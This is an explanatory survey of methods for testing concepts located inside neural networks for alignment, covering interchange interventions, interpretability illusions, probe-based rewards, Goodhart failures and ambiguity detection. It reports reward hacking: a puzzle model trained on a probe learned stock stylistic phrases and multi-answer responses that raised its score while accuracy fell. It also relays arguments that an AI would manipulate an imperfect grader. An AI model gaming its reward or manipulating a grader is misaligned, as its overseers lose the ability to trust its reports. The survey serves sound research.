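DAS learns its axes only from the model's answers after each copy, so it has no reason to prefer natural activations. Grant and colleagues add a penalty called the *counterfactual latent loss*. For each copy, they collect natural states in which the variables already have the values that the copy should produce, and average them. If z is this average along the axes that hold a variable, and ẑ is the edited state along the same axes, the penalty is

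½ |ẑ − z|² − ½ cos(ẑ, z),

summed over the variables. It is low when the edited state is close to the average and points the same way. Training minimises this penalty, either alone or in a weighted sum with the usual DAS loss.

They tested it on artificial activations with ten classes, arranged in a grid along two meaningful directions and mixed with 16 dimensions of noise. On classes left out of training, the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance along the two directions from 0.032 to 0.007. Interchange intervention accuracy was above 99% either way. In a harder test, they fitted the axes on a tightly spaced group of classes and applied them to a widely spaced group, or the reverse. The penalty then gave higher accuracy than ordinary DAS. Across 30 training runs, the distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the shifted task, but the effect was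 modest. An increase of 0.1 in the distance went with a drop of about 3.4 percentage points in accuracy.

Grant and colleagues tested the penalty on a real model using the price-comparison experiment from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which had applied a version of DAS to Alpaca. Adding a small amount of the penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. The original result therefore did not need all of its divergence, though the part removed may have been harmless. They have no reliable way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence, so the penalty discourages both.

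Using an average as the target of an edit can also cause problems. In the tree network above, the average of the two healthy states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which makes P, Q and R all zero, so the network would classify the average healthy tree as sick. An edit that produced exactly this state would fail even though it avoided the hidden pathway.

The penalty also requires natural examples with known values of the concept. Prices vary so much that the dataset contained few matches, and Grant and colleagues had to generate a suitable prompt for every copy. A program can do this for prices, but for tree health someone would have to find trees that they already know how to judge.

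### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already argued that copying along a direction can create what they call an interpretability illusion. Their toy network receives a number x, computes the hidden activations (x, 0, x), and outputs

0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The activation h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. h₂ is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed. Only h₃ carries the signal from the input to the output. We copy a value from a source run with x = 5 into a base run with x = 1.

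| Edit to the base run | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Copy h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Copy along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Editing along the halfway direction changes h₂ by half the difference in h₁ between the runs. The output is exactly right, even though h₃, the only activation that normally affects it, still has its old value.

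To detect this, Makelov and colleagues proposed removing the part of the direction that lies in the next layer's null space and copying along the remainder. They count the direction as an illusion if most of the effect disappears. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, applied this test to h₃ in the same toy network. The remainder of h₃ is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying along it raises the output only from 1 to 1.8. So 80% of the effect disappears, and the test rejects the one direction that everyone agrees is genuine. The halfway direction loses only 60%, so it scores better than h₃. Rescaling the remainders to length 1 doesn't separate the two directions, because both then keep their full effect.

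Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". They argue that a real network's activations will usually vary in directions that don't affect the next layer, and that a method should be able to discover how these directions interact with the rest. This is good support for the claim that the network can produce the right output along a certain direction, but weaker support for the claim that it normally does, since h₂ has never carried a signal in the toy example.

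In natural states h₁ always equals h₃, so neither (1, 0, 5) nor (3, 2, 1) can occur naturally, and unnaturalness alone doesn't distinguish the two edits. They differ in that copying h₃ uses a connection that is active on ordinary inputs.

Wu and colleagues also disputed the evidence that such illusions occur in real models. Makelov and colleagues had searched GPT-2 for a representation of a name's position, using the name-picking task IOI. In the layers where they reported an illusion, interchange intervention accuracy was at most 4.2%, while the model solved 91.6% of cases. Wu and colleagues, who reached about 70% elsewhere in the model, regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had relied on a different measure, the relative change in the model's preference between two names. This change can be about 50% when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to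 0.5025, which doesn't change the model's answer.

A second experiment trained a direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks, and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues objected that almost any direction would pass this test if it transfers the final answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

### Mappings flexible enough to fit anything

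Researchers use DAS to look for a variable along straight axes. If a network stores the variable in a more complicated way, they could replace the rotation with a flexible non-linear mapping that transforms the activations, swap some of the new coordinates, and then reverse the transformation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under a few conditions, an unrestricted mapping can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it, so passing the test is uninformative.

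The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has activations that lead to each possible output. The set of possible inputs must also be countable, as it is for text, and the network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. A sufficiently flexible mapping can then identify the inputs from their activations, compute what the algorithm would answer after the copy, and select activations that make the network give that answer. In that case, the mapping performs the computation that the researcher meant to find in the network.

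This also happens with mappings that researchers can train in practice. Sutter and colleagues used the same name-picking task with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Non-linear mappings reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on untrained models with random weights. The largest model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer mapping had near-perfect accuracy throughout training. A linear mapping's accuracy roughly followed the model's progress and approached 100% only when the model was fully trained.

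Restricting researchers to linear mappings therefore makes the test somewhat informative again, but the test could then miss important concepts that are non-linear. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, but they cite small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear way. They also note that some neuroscientists consider even arbitrary linear mappings too permissive.

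*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) supports that worry by showing that a linear mapping can join two directions that are unrelated in the model. Suppose a language model has one direction that controls whether the next verb is singular (−1) or plural (+1), and an unused one that happens to be −3 after "the man" and +3 after "the woman". Copying along the direction halfway between them, from a "woman" run into a "man" run, adds 3 to both. The verb direction goes from −1 to 2, and the model writes "the man are", so it appears to use gender to choose the verb. Unlike the dormant activation in Makelov and colleagues' example, the verb direction is active in normal use. DAS with slightly more freedom than a rotation found such features in pretrained models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

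When researchers locate a concept, their mapping may combine a direction that represents green crowns with one that controls whether the model recommends felling a tree. Copying values along the combined direction would then change the recommendation as predicted, even if the model never based it on the crown. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where in a network each variable is represented.

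Further restrictions help. Researchers can run the same search on a network with random weights and discount any success that also appears there. They can prefer the simplest mapping that works, although Sutter, Minder and colleagues found no principled way to trade simplicity against accuracy. They can also require the mapping to work on new kinds of input. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, the non-linear mapping for the name-picking task failed. That is encouraging, because this test should rule out mappings that memorise the training data without ruling out one that has found the model's own variable. But passing shows only that the mapping extends to new names, and researchers must again choose which inputs to hold out.

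### When an unnatural state is still informative

These precautions are awkward for alignment because an edit that stays close to natural activations mostly recombines what familiar inputs have already produced, and a located concept most needs testing on unfamiliar ones. But an edit that moves further from natural activations may activate a pathway that no input ever would.

The value of the second kind depends partly on the claim it is meant to support. In their talk, Grant and colleagues distinguish finding *a* pathway that does something from finding *the* pathway that does it. The edited oak is good evidence that the tree network can reach "healthy" through R, but poor evidence about how it recognises healthy trees. A developer who wants to steer a model may need only the weaker claim, but a plan that makes the concept an AI's goal needs the stronger one, because the AI will apply the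 concept through whatever pathway its own inputs activate.

Testing a model in an unnatural state is also more informative when the prediction is unlikely to come true by accident. Many artefacts could flip a yes-or-no answer. Othello-GPT's legal moves on unreachable boards are stronger evidence, because a hidden pathway would have had to imitate the rules of the game to produce them. Success on such a detailed prediction is also stronger evidence than failure, since a model with an accurate internal board might still break down in such a strange state. For tree health, a comparable prediction might cover how one edit changes the model's forecast of next year's growth, its advice on watering and its answer about the roots.

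Whether a state counts as natural also depends on which inputs the researchers collected. A plan involving fertiliser and green paint might produce a state that no summer photograph does, and selecting plans for a high concept score pushes a planner towards such states. The edit to the sick oak shows that the network would call any tree healthy if its activations were (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), but not whether any real input produces those activations. If someone finds one that does, the hidden pathway is a fault in the concept rather than an artefact of the experiment.

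## Searching for cases where the concept score and the real thing come apart

Editing a network's activations can show that the network would classify a sick tree as healthy in some internal state, but not whether any real input produces that state. Researchers can look for such inputs directly by having a program find the cases with the highest concept score, then checking whether these are examples of the intended thing. A planner with the concept as its goal would run much the same search, but nobody would check the result before the planner acted on it.

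### Optimization as a test

The test has three steps:

1. Choose a space of possible cases and search it for a high concept score.
2. Judge the winning case by a standard that doesn't depend on the score, such as a measurement, a person's inspection or a program that can compute the right answer.
3. Repeat with stronger searches, which compare more cases or train for longer, and plot the score and the judged quality side by side.

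If the concept refers to the intended thing, the two curves should rise together. If it doesn't, the score will at some point keep rising while the quality levels off or falls.

Suppose a planner draws n plans for a tree at random and picks the one with the highest concept score. For almost all plans, the score equals the tree's real health, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. But one plan in 10,000 involves green paint, which gives a score of 12 and a real health of 0. The planner picks an ordinary plan only if none of the n plans involves paint, and the probability of that is 0.9999^n. The best of n ordinary plans has an average health of 10n/(n + 1), so the average health of the chosen tree is

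0.9999^n × 10n/(n + 1).

| Plans compared | Average concept score | Average real health |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.2 | 9.0 |
| 10,000 | 11.3 | 3.7 |
| 100,000 | 12.0 | 0.0 |

At first, searching through more plans makes the tree healthier. A researcher who stopped at 100 plans would find the score almost equal to the tree's health, and might conclude that the concept was safe to optimize.

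The search leaves people with far fewer cases to judge. If a program compares 100,000 plans and a person inspects only the winner, they will almost certainly see a painted tree. The search finds the case for them, but they still have to judge it correctly. If the paint fooled the inspector too, the judged health would rise with the score, and the plot would show no fault.

One real counterexample refutes the claim that the concept matches the intended thing throughout the space being searched. If a search finds none, that is evidence only that searches of similar strength in the same space would also find none.

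The choice of search space therefore matters as much as the strength of the search. A search over inputs usually starts from a familiar case and makes small changes until the concept's classification changes, so it tests cases near the concept's boundary. The results are fairly easy to judge, because changing one word in a description of a healthy tree rarely makes the tree sick. A search over actions, or over policies (the rules by which a system chooses its actions), looks for whatever raises the score. It can reach extreme cases far from any familiar one, and someone then has to judge their outcomes. It is also closer to what a planner does. An odd choice of words that raises the score for tree health is a fault in the concept, but it may never matter to a planner whose actions are things like applying fertiliser or paint.

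### Small changes to the input

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, define robustness as the result of a search. Let x be a text and z the autoencoder features that it activates. They look for the changed text x′, with features z′, that solves

maximise d(z, z′) subject to e(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where e counts the changed tokens and d is the share of the most active features that the two texts do not have in common. They also ran the search towards a target, looking for a slightly changed text whose features resembled those of an unrelated one. In both cases they allowed themselves a single changed or added token.

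In the main experiment, on the language model Gemma2-9B, a one-token change to the text reduced the overlap with the original text's features to between 20% and 30%, or nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text's features. More than 60% of the individual features selected as targets could also be switched, and about 90% when the aim was to turn a feature off. Other models and datasets showed similar trends.

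The model's own activations changed much less. Li and colleagues trained probes on them to recognise the broad character of each text, such as whether a news headline was about business. After the deliberately chosen changes, the share of positive cases that the probes missed rose by 4.5 percentage points in the worst of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and by at most 2.3 points in the others. The activations still mostly encoded the subject, even though the autoencoder's description of it changed. But the probes covered only one broad concept per dataset, so they could have missed the loss of a finer distinction.

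Ordinary rewording also reduced the overlap. The language model GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym, and the overlap fell by about 30% on average. Li and colleagues did not repeat their check of the model's activations for the synonyms, so some of the drop may come from the model rather than the autoencoder. None of the individual features they tracked switched on or off.

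The synonym experiment suggested that single features used to represent concepts were stable, but the directed search found single tokens that switched most of them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the directed search could use any token, including one that changes what the text means. Li and colleagues assume that meaning changes roughly in proportion to the number of changed tokens, but adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In some of their counterexamples, the features may have changed because the meaning did.

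The search also failed to activate the features that were least active for a text. Li and colleagues suspect that many of these are dead, meaning that no input activates them. They ran everything on a single graphics processor and expect more computation to produce stronger results.

Instead of assuming that a small change preserves the meaning, researchers can use a logical rule as the judge. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, proposed this for image classifiers. If a picture shows something red and octagonal, a classifier of traffic signs should call it a stop sign. They attach probes for "red" and "octagonal" to the classifier's inner layers and search for a small change to the picture that breaks the rule. One way to measure how badly a picture breaks it is

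min(red, octagonal, 1 − stop sign),

where each term is a confidence between 0 and 1. With confidences of 0.9 for red, 0.8 for octagonal and 0.1 for stop sign, the result is min(0.9, 0.8, 0.9) = 0.8, a clear violation.

Such a search can find faults that an ordinary search for misclassified pictures would miss. For example, a picture breaks the rule that anything not octagonal is not a stop sign if the classifier still outputs "stop sign" but the octagon probe no longer detects an octagon. An ordinary search would not count this as a success because the classifier's output hasn't changed. Dankworth and Schwalbe also prove that adding concepts never enlarges the set of outputs that count as failures. A picture breaks the rule "red and octagonal means stop sign" only if the probes detect both red and an octagon and the classifier does not label it a stop sign, whereas an ordinary search requires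 only the wrong label.

Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in a longer paper also called *Attack logics, not outputs*, tested the idea by retraining networks on the counterexamples. In one experiment, they pasted a small coloured rectangle into each picture of a traffic sign, using a different rectangle for each class, so that a network could learn the rectangles and ignore the signs. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is 1 for a network that finds every positive case and raises no false alarms. On test pictures that the search had not altered, one network scored 0.132 before retraining, 0.926 after retraining on ordinary counterexamples and 0.939 after retraining on violations of the rules. Of the other four networks, two improved slightly more with the rules and two showed no difference. However, repairing the faults that one search finds gives less protection against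 a different search. When tested on ordinary counterexamples, the same network scored only 0.676 after retraining on rule violations, compared with 0.885 after retraining on ordinary counterexamples.

The same method could test a located concept without anyone having to judge whether an unfamiliar tree is healthy. If a direction stands for tree health, no description should score highly on both that direction and the one for "the roots are dying". A program could search for descriptions that do. Each one it found would prove that at least one of the two directions is wrong about that case, but not which one. Finding none would be harder to interpret because, as Dankworth and colleagues warn, a network can satisfy a rule almost perfectly while relying on a shortcut. For example, if the probe for red never responds, the rule "red and octagonal means stop sign" holds for every picture, whatever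 the classifier does.

### Concept scores as rewards

Training a model to raise a concept score is a search for policies that score highly. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) discusses helper models that train or check a main system, and argues that the main system is more likely to exploit a helper that supplies its training signal than one whose output has little to do with the training objective. The likelihood also depends on how capable the main system is and how much computation is available to it. Three more recent studies used concepts found inside a model as targets for a search to maximise, with very different results.

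In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) ran the complete test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. The model worked on Countdown puzzles, which require using arithmetic to reach a target from a few given numbers, each used exactly once. For example, given 97, 11 and 46 and a target of 62, it can answer 97 − 46 + 11. A short program can check any answer, so the independent standard was exact. After training the model on the program's verdicts, they fitted a linear probe to its activations at the end of its reasoning to predict whether the answer would be right. The probe had an AUROC of 0.982.

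Yeung and Ramaswamy first used this probe in a mild search. The model wrote 16 answers to each puzzle, and using the probe to pick one raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. They then trained for 100 more steps with the probe's output as the only reward. They did this once with the model they had fitted the probe to, and once with an earlier version that had not yet been trained on the program's verdicts.

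| Training step | Later model: probe score | Later model: accuracy | Earlier model: probe score | Earlier model: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% | 0.47 | 30% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 58% | 0.86 | 19% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 53% | 0.96 | 22% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% | 0.99 | 20% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32% | 0.99 | 17% |

A researcher who stopped at step 20 would have seen the score rise and accuracy stay steady with the later model, but the score and accuracy had already diverged by then with the earlier one.

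The models had learned to write in a style the probe associated with correct answers. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven stylistic markers, such as "step by step" and numbered lists. In the model trained only on the program's verdicts, 15% of responses contained at least three markers, and the number of markers correlated with correctness at 0.32. When they trained the earlier version on the probe, every response contained at least three, and the correlation fell to 0.03. Given 62, 58, 89 and 68 and a target of 25, this model wrote that it would analyse the puzzle step by step, then answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84. The later model exploited a different fault in the same probe by producing long responses that contained many answers.

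Prasad and colleagues used probes to reward a model for retracting or correcting its false claims, and trained it for 360 steps without any such collapse. They report a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but this figure doesn't measure how much optimization the probes withstood, because only 10 of the 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims to begin with. Another 35 came from placing the corrections in the text while the model was still writing, which made its later claims more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The original model achieved a reduction of about 31% without any training when probes flagged its doubtful claims and its own corrections were placed in the text.

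Other results from the same experiment are better evidence that the probes remained accurate under the search. The share of false claims that the model properly corrected was still rising at step 360. In a separate test without training, the probes chose the best of up to 256 attempts by the original model, and the success rate kept rising with more attempts. The trained model also made almost as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not learned to avoid errors by being vague. Prasad and colleagues also report that the reward probes worked equally well on the trained model's activations, which suggests that training changed what the model wrote more than how it represented errors.

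*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes a search over the actions of a simulated robot. In a small pilot, some sparse autoencoder features in the robot's control model, Octo-Base, were associated with success. Without further training, researchers used these features to rank candidate action sequences and choose among them. The chosen sequences scored much higher than random ones. But the robot succeeded in one of four episodes, compared with three under the researchers' sampling procedure without the ranking and all four under the model's normal procedure.

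Sequences chosen at random, or with random features, also succeeded in one of four episodes. The experiment therefore shows that a higher score did not help, but it does not show that pursuing the score did harm. There were also very few episodes. If the ranking made no difference and four of eight episodes succeeded, a split of three to one or worse against the ranking would still occur by chance about 24% of the time (17 cases in 70).

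### Why one probe held up and another failed

Accuracy on familiar cases does not explain the difference. The probe that failed on the puzzles had an AUROC of 0.982, while Prasad and colleagues' reward probes had AUROCs of about 0.88.

Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute their result to how much the training signal depended on the probe, and two of their other experiments support this. In one, they multiplied the probe's output by the checking program's verdict, which was 1 for a right answer and at most 0.1 for a wrong one. A wrong answer in perfect style could therefore earn at most 0.1, and accuracy did not collapse. In the other, the probe chose which four of every eight attempts the model learned from, but the program set the rewards. Accuracy held up there too. Both versions slightly outperformed training on the program's verdicts alone, but a cautious analysis could not distinguish the differences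 from chance. Both also needed a checking program throughout training, and anyone who had such a program for human values would have little need for the probe. Dependence on a probe also cannot be the whole explanation, because Prasad and colleagues used their probes as a reward too.

Prasad and colleagues applied the probe to activations from the same frozen copy of the original model throughout. Yeung and Ramaswamy replaced the copy in each round with the latest version of the model. In their setup, changes in the model's activations could therefore raise the reward even if the text stayed the same.

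There is some evidence that the activations did change. Before the training on the probe, pushing the later model's activations along the probe's direction affected accuracy no more than pushing them in a random direction. After the training, accuracy was 8 points higher with the probe's direction than with a random one. Another direction related to correctness showed no such gap. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that training had turned a direction that merely predicted correctness into one that partly controlled it. The evidence is thin, since they tested only about 100 puzzles and the gap arose mainly because the random push lowered accuracy. Using an unchanging copy of the model would also not have prevented the fault they documented best, which is that the probe mistakes an orderly style for correctness. It would make the same mistake on any copy given the same text.

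What the probes learned to distinguish may matter more. Yeung and Ramaswamy fitted theirs to responses in which good style and right answers tended to occur together, with no matched set of badly written right answers and well-written wrong ones. They suggest such a set as a remedy but did not try it. Prasad and colleagues trained their reward probes on successful and failed attempts at the behaviour they wanted to reward, with separate probes for retractions and corrections. They also multiplied the probe's output by ratings of whether the text was legible and on topic, which blocked some easy ways to raise the reward.

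Doing the task properly was probably also easier in Prasad and colleagues' study than in the puzzle study. A model can nearly always retract a doubtful claim, and good retractions earned credit there. The small puzzle model can solve only about half of its puzzles, and a few stock phrases are easier to learn than the arithmetic it would need for the rest. This complicates the prediction that more capable systems will exploit a helper more. Gemma-3-12B has more than 20 times as many parameters as the puzzle model, yet it did not learn to exploit the probes, perhaps because it could do what they were meant to reward.

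No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. All three studies could detect a failure only because they had a separate way to check the truth: a program for the puzzles, a simulator for the robot, and a stronger model with web search for the factual claims. The stronger model is the least independent check, because it also labelled the data for the probes. If it tended to accept plausible corrections that no website contradicts, the probes would learn to do the same, and the model being trained would increasingly agree with its grader during training. Prasad and colleagues audited the grades by hand to guard against this.

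### Does a goal have to survive the search?

Wentworth and Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, agree that a flawed score will fail if something searches hard enough for its errors. They disagree about whether an AI's goal has to face such a search.

Wentworth blames Goodhart failures on regimes where a measure breaks down altogether. He wants concepts that people can optimize as hard as they like, and he thinks some exist. His standard example is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose a designer wants to keep a number X secret, and X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. If the designer requires only that a public signal Y be uncorrelated with X, Y = X² qualifies, because the positive and negative values of X cancel out. But anyone who sees Y learns whether X is zero. Requiring zero mutual information would rule out this signal, because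 Y could then reveal nothing about X.

A commenter on Wentworth's work suggested that some measures hold up because they depend on a few known causes and have no hidden ones. The pressure of a gas in a box is one such measure, since it depends on causes such as the number of molecules and the temperature. Grades are different because a student can raise them by understanding the subject, cheating or memorising, and pressure to get better grades encourages whichever is easiest. On this view, researchers could start a search by listing everything that raises a concept score. The score for green crowns rises with good health, fertiliser and paint, but only good health is the intended cause.

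Turner doubts that anyone will find a measure of human values that holds up under an unlimited search, and thinks a well-designed agent would not need one. In Turner's example, a mother wants her son to work hard at school. If she makes him want whatever she would *rate* as hard work, he has a reason to look for ways to fool her. If she instead makes him want to work hard, he might notice that his friends' talk about a video game will distract him in class, and walk away from them. He would have no reason to look for thoughts that trick him into believing he had worked.

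An AI that cared about diamonds would be like the boy who wants to work hard. It could predict that a plan to fool its own judgement would lead to few diamonds, so it would avoid such plans. It might still overrate a plan by accident, as a person in a bad mood might misjudge one of three research projects, but it would not be searching for its own errors. Turner adds that human values would fail the test too. Someone can love candy even though no part of their brain would still lead them to candy if a program maximised that part's activity without limit. If Turner is right, a counterexample found by a powerful search does not show that a concept would make a bad goal.

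Critics replied that, however an AI thinks, people need its plans to be strongly selected for good outcomes, and somebody must explain why they would be selected for those rather than something else. They doubted that giving an AI exactly the right values is any easier than building a perfect grader. They argued that an AI with an imperfect grader would manipulate it, and an AI with imperfect values would compete with people for resources to spend on values they don't share. Turner answered that values do not have to be exact. For example, a person who prefers pink diamonds and a person who prefers white ones will both make diamonds. Another critic pointed out that graders can also tolerate small faults. If a grader compares each plan with a billion stored patterns and averages the results, deleting a few patterns hardly changes the average.

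One participant also feared that an AI that searches for the best of all plans would defeat one that doesn't. Turner thinks the reverse, because a search through all plans must include those most likely to corrupt the searcher's judgement, and defending against them wastes effort. Turner concedes that someone else could fool the agent by controlling what it observes.

Turner's argument covers only part of the problem for a located concept, because it gives an agent a reason to avoid only what would be mistakes by the standard of its own concept. If the agent's "healthy tree" direction represents green crowns, ordering paint to make the trees look green is not a mistake by that standard, and reflecting on its own thinking will not help the agent.

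Retargeting the search also comes close to the design that Turner warns against, since it makes a high concept score the planner's aim. But a score's faults can be exploited even if no agent seeks them out. Turner excludes rewards during training from the argument, on the grounds that a reward shapes a model without necessarily becoming its aim. Training the puzzle model reinforced whatever raised the probe score, which was enough to exploit the probe's faults even if the model never aimed for a high score.

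Turner's argument is stronger on how demanding the test should be. A concept only has to work in the searches that will actually use it. How often those searches go wrong depends on which plans the planner proposes, as well as how many. Suppose it mostly proposes things that have worked before, so that paint appears in only one plan in a million. A planner that compared 10,000 plans would then choose paint about 1% of the time instead of 63%. To rely on such figures, researchers need a search at least as strong as the planner's, over the kinds of plan it would propose. They may not have one if the planner is more capable than any search they can run.

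## Comparing rival concepts and staying within the tested range

A search for high concept scores can turn up a painted tree, but a person still has to notice that it is painted. Other methods are meant to flag doubtful cases before anyone judges them. A system can compare several concepts that fit the same labels, keep to cases that closely resemble approved ones, or check whether a concept responds to a new case for the usual reason.

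### Asking where the rivals disagree

According to an old story, the US Army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It worked so well that the researchers grew suspicious. They found that their pictures showed every Soviet tank in sunshine and every American tank under cloud, so the network had learned to measure brightness. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues treat this as a parable, but they also mention a laboratory where a classifier learned to identify bugs on microscope slides by the size of the bubbles, because staff had prepared the slides for different bugs on different days. They use the term inductive ambiguity identification for the problem of getting a system to notice when its training examples don't settle a case, and to ask about it.

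Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* uses a version of the story in which the pictures show either tanks on sunny days or the same field without tanks on cloudy days. At least three concepts fit all the labels.

| Picture | "Tank" | "Sunny day" | "Bright picture" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, sunny day, bright (labelled) | yes | yes | yes |
| No tank, cloudy day, dim (labelled) | no | no | no |
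| Tank, cloudy day, dim | yes | no | no |
| No tank, sunny day, underexposed | no | yes | no |

A yes-or-no answer can split three rival concepts into only two groups, so one picture may not be enough to identify the right concept. The picture of the tank on a cloudy day is a good first test, because a "yes" leaves only "tank". If the answer is "no", the underexposed picture of the empty field separates the other two.

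A system can also ask many questions and still miss the ambiguity. If it already classifies pictures by brightness, it may show people random patterns of pixels at intermediate brightness to find the exact boundary. The people, unaware of what it is testing, answer "not a tank" every time, and the system learns to count only very bright pictures as tanks. As one remedy, Arbital suggests blocking the concept the system has learned and seeing whether it can learn a substantially different one.

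A commenter thought a moderately sophisticated system could already predict what people would say about two proposed classifications, so the hard part was getting it to act on that prediction. The reply was that a system can't rely on such predictions while it is still learning what a "user" is and what users want.

### A learner that answers or abstains

"Knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008, makes disagreement between rivals the rule for when to ask. Jessica Taylor describes it as a game in MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from 2016:

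1. The game begins with a true concept h*, which must belong to the learner's set of candidates H.
2. In each round an input x arrives. The correct answer is h*(x), for example the probability that a person would label a picture "cat".
3. The learner can give an answer, but it loses the whole game if the answer is wrong by more than ε. Or it can abstain and see a label.

The learner keeps every candidate that has done well so far and answers only when they all agree to within ε. It must avoid losing and can abstain only a limited number of times.

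If the labels contain no noise, a learner with k candidate concepts abstains at most k − 1 times, which means at most two questions in the tank example. It abstains only when at least two remaining candidates disagree, and the label it then receives rules out at least one of them but never the true concept. When the learner does answer, it is always right, because the remaining candidates all agree and the true concept is among them.

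The number of questions needed depends on how the candidates differ. In the earlier diamond example, each question about an unseen combination halves the 64 remaining rules, so six questions are enough. But suppose a machine has 64 valves, and each of 64 candidates marks a different valve as the only dangerous one. A "safe" answer about one valve eliminates only one candidate, so the learner may need 63 questions.

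This guarantee doesn't require the inputs to be random draws, so it suits a planner that selects its own cases. Taylor and colleagues compare it with conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible labels that includes the right one about 95% of the time. Conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble random draws from the same source as the old ones, which is no longer true if an army starts disguising its tanks. An error rate of 5% is also too high when a single mistake could be disastrous. However, the efficient KWIK algorithms known in 2016 worked only for small finite sets of candidates or for linear concepts with few dimensions.

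### Training classifiers to disagree

Nobody can list every rule that a large neural network could learn, so some researchers train a small set of rivals instead. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, call their method DivDis. Their running example is a set of pictures in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One network has several output "heads", each of which is a separate classifier, and all of them must fit these labels. The network also receives unlabelled pictures from the new setting, such as cows on sand, and training minimises

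Σ fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ balance(fᵢ).

The first term is the error of each head fᵢ on the labelled pictures. I(fᵢ; fⱼ) is the mutual information between the predictions of two heads on the unlabelled pictures. The last term stops a head from giving all the unlabelled pictures the same label. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty.

Rewarding heads only for disagreeing would not work, because a head could reverse another head's predictions and still use the same feature. If the two labels are equally common, the mutual information between two heads' predictions is 1 bit whether they always agree or always disagree. It is zero when knowing one head's prediction doesn't help predict the other's, as with an animal detector and a background detector on pictures where each animal appears equally often against each background.

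DivDis then finds the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, asks a person to label a few, and keeps the most accurate head. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained on photographs in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. With 16 new labels, DivDis was right 82.4% of the time on the hardest of the four combinations of bird and background. Two classifiers trained independently, without being trained to disagree, reached 34.8%, and using labels to choose between them raised accuracy only to 36.0%.

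The results were weaker on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, where DivDis scored 55.0% on the hardest group. A competing method scored 81.1% when researchers tuned it on that group, but only 40.6% when they tuned it on average accuracy.

A person may also be able to choose a head without judging any unfamiliar case. Lee and colleagues joined pictures of digits to pictures of vehicles, so that either half predicted the label. Even on an ordinary training picture, a map of the regions each head relied on showed that one used the digit and the other the vehicle. Someone who knew that the vehicle mattered could then choose the head that used it. The equivalent for a located concept would be seeing that one direction depends on a tree's roots and another on its leaves, provided researchers can read the map correctly.

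The unlabelled cases strongly affect which rivals emerge. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) reports that DivDis finds both the intended rule and the misleading one when the unlabelled data mixes their features evenly, but misses the intended rule when the data reverses the correlation. This happens because DivDis penalizes mutual information between the detectors' predictions. If every new cow stands on sand and every new camel on grass, an animal detector and a background detector always disagree, so their mutual information is as high as if they always agreed, and training discourages that pair.

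*Agree to Disagree* (2022) describes a similar method, which aims to spread a group of classifiers over all the solutions that fit the training data. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) removes the need for a separate set of unlabelled examples. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports that when labels are subjective, whether training should preserve or suppress disagreement depends on how the labellers disagree.

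Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of the company Aligned AI, works on concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to cases where the features behind it no longer occur together. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, from AXRP, he gives the example of pictures that show either two zeros or two ones, with one digit above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could also use the upper left curve of one zero, or any of hundreds of other fragments. Pictures of a zero above a one make the choice between top and bottom important, while pictures that combine halves of different digits would make other choices important. A system can therefore use new, unlabelled experience to learn which rival concepts are worth separating.

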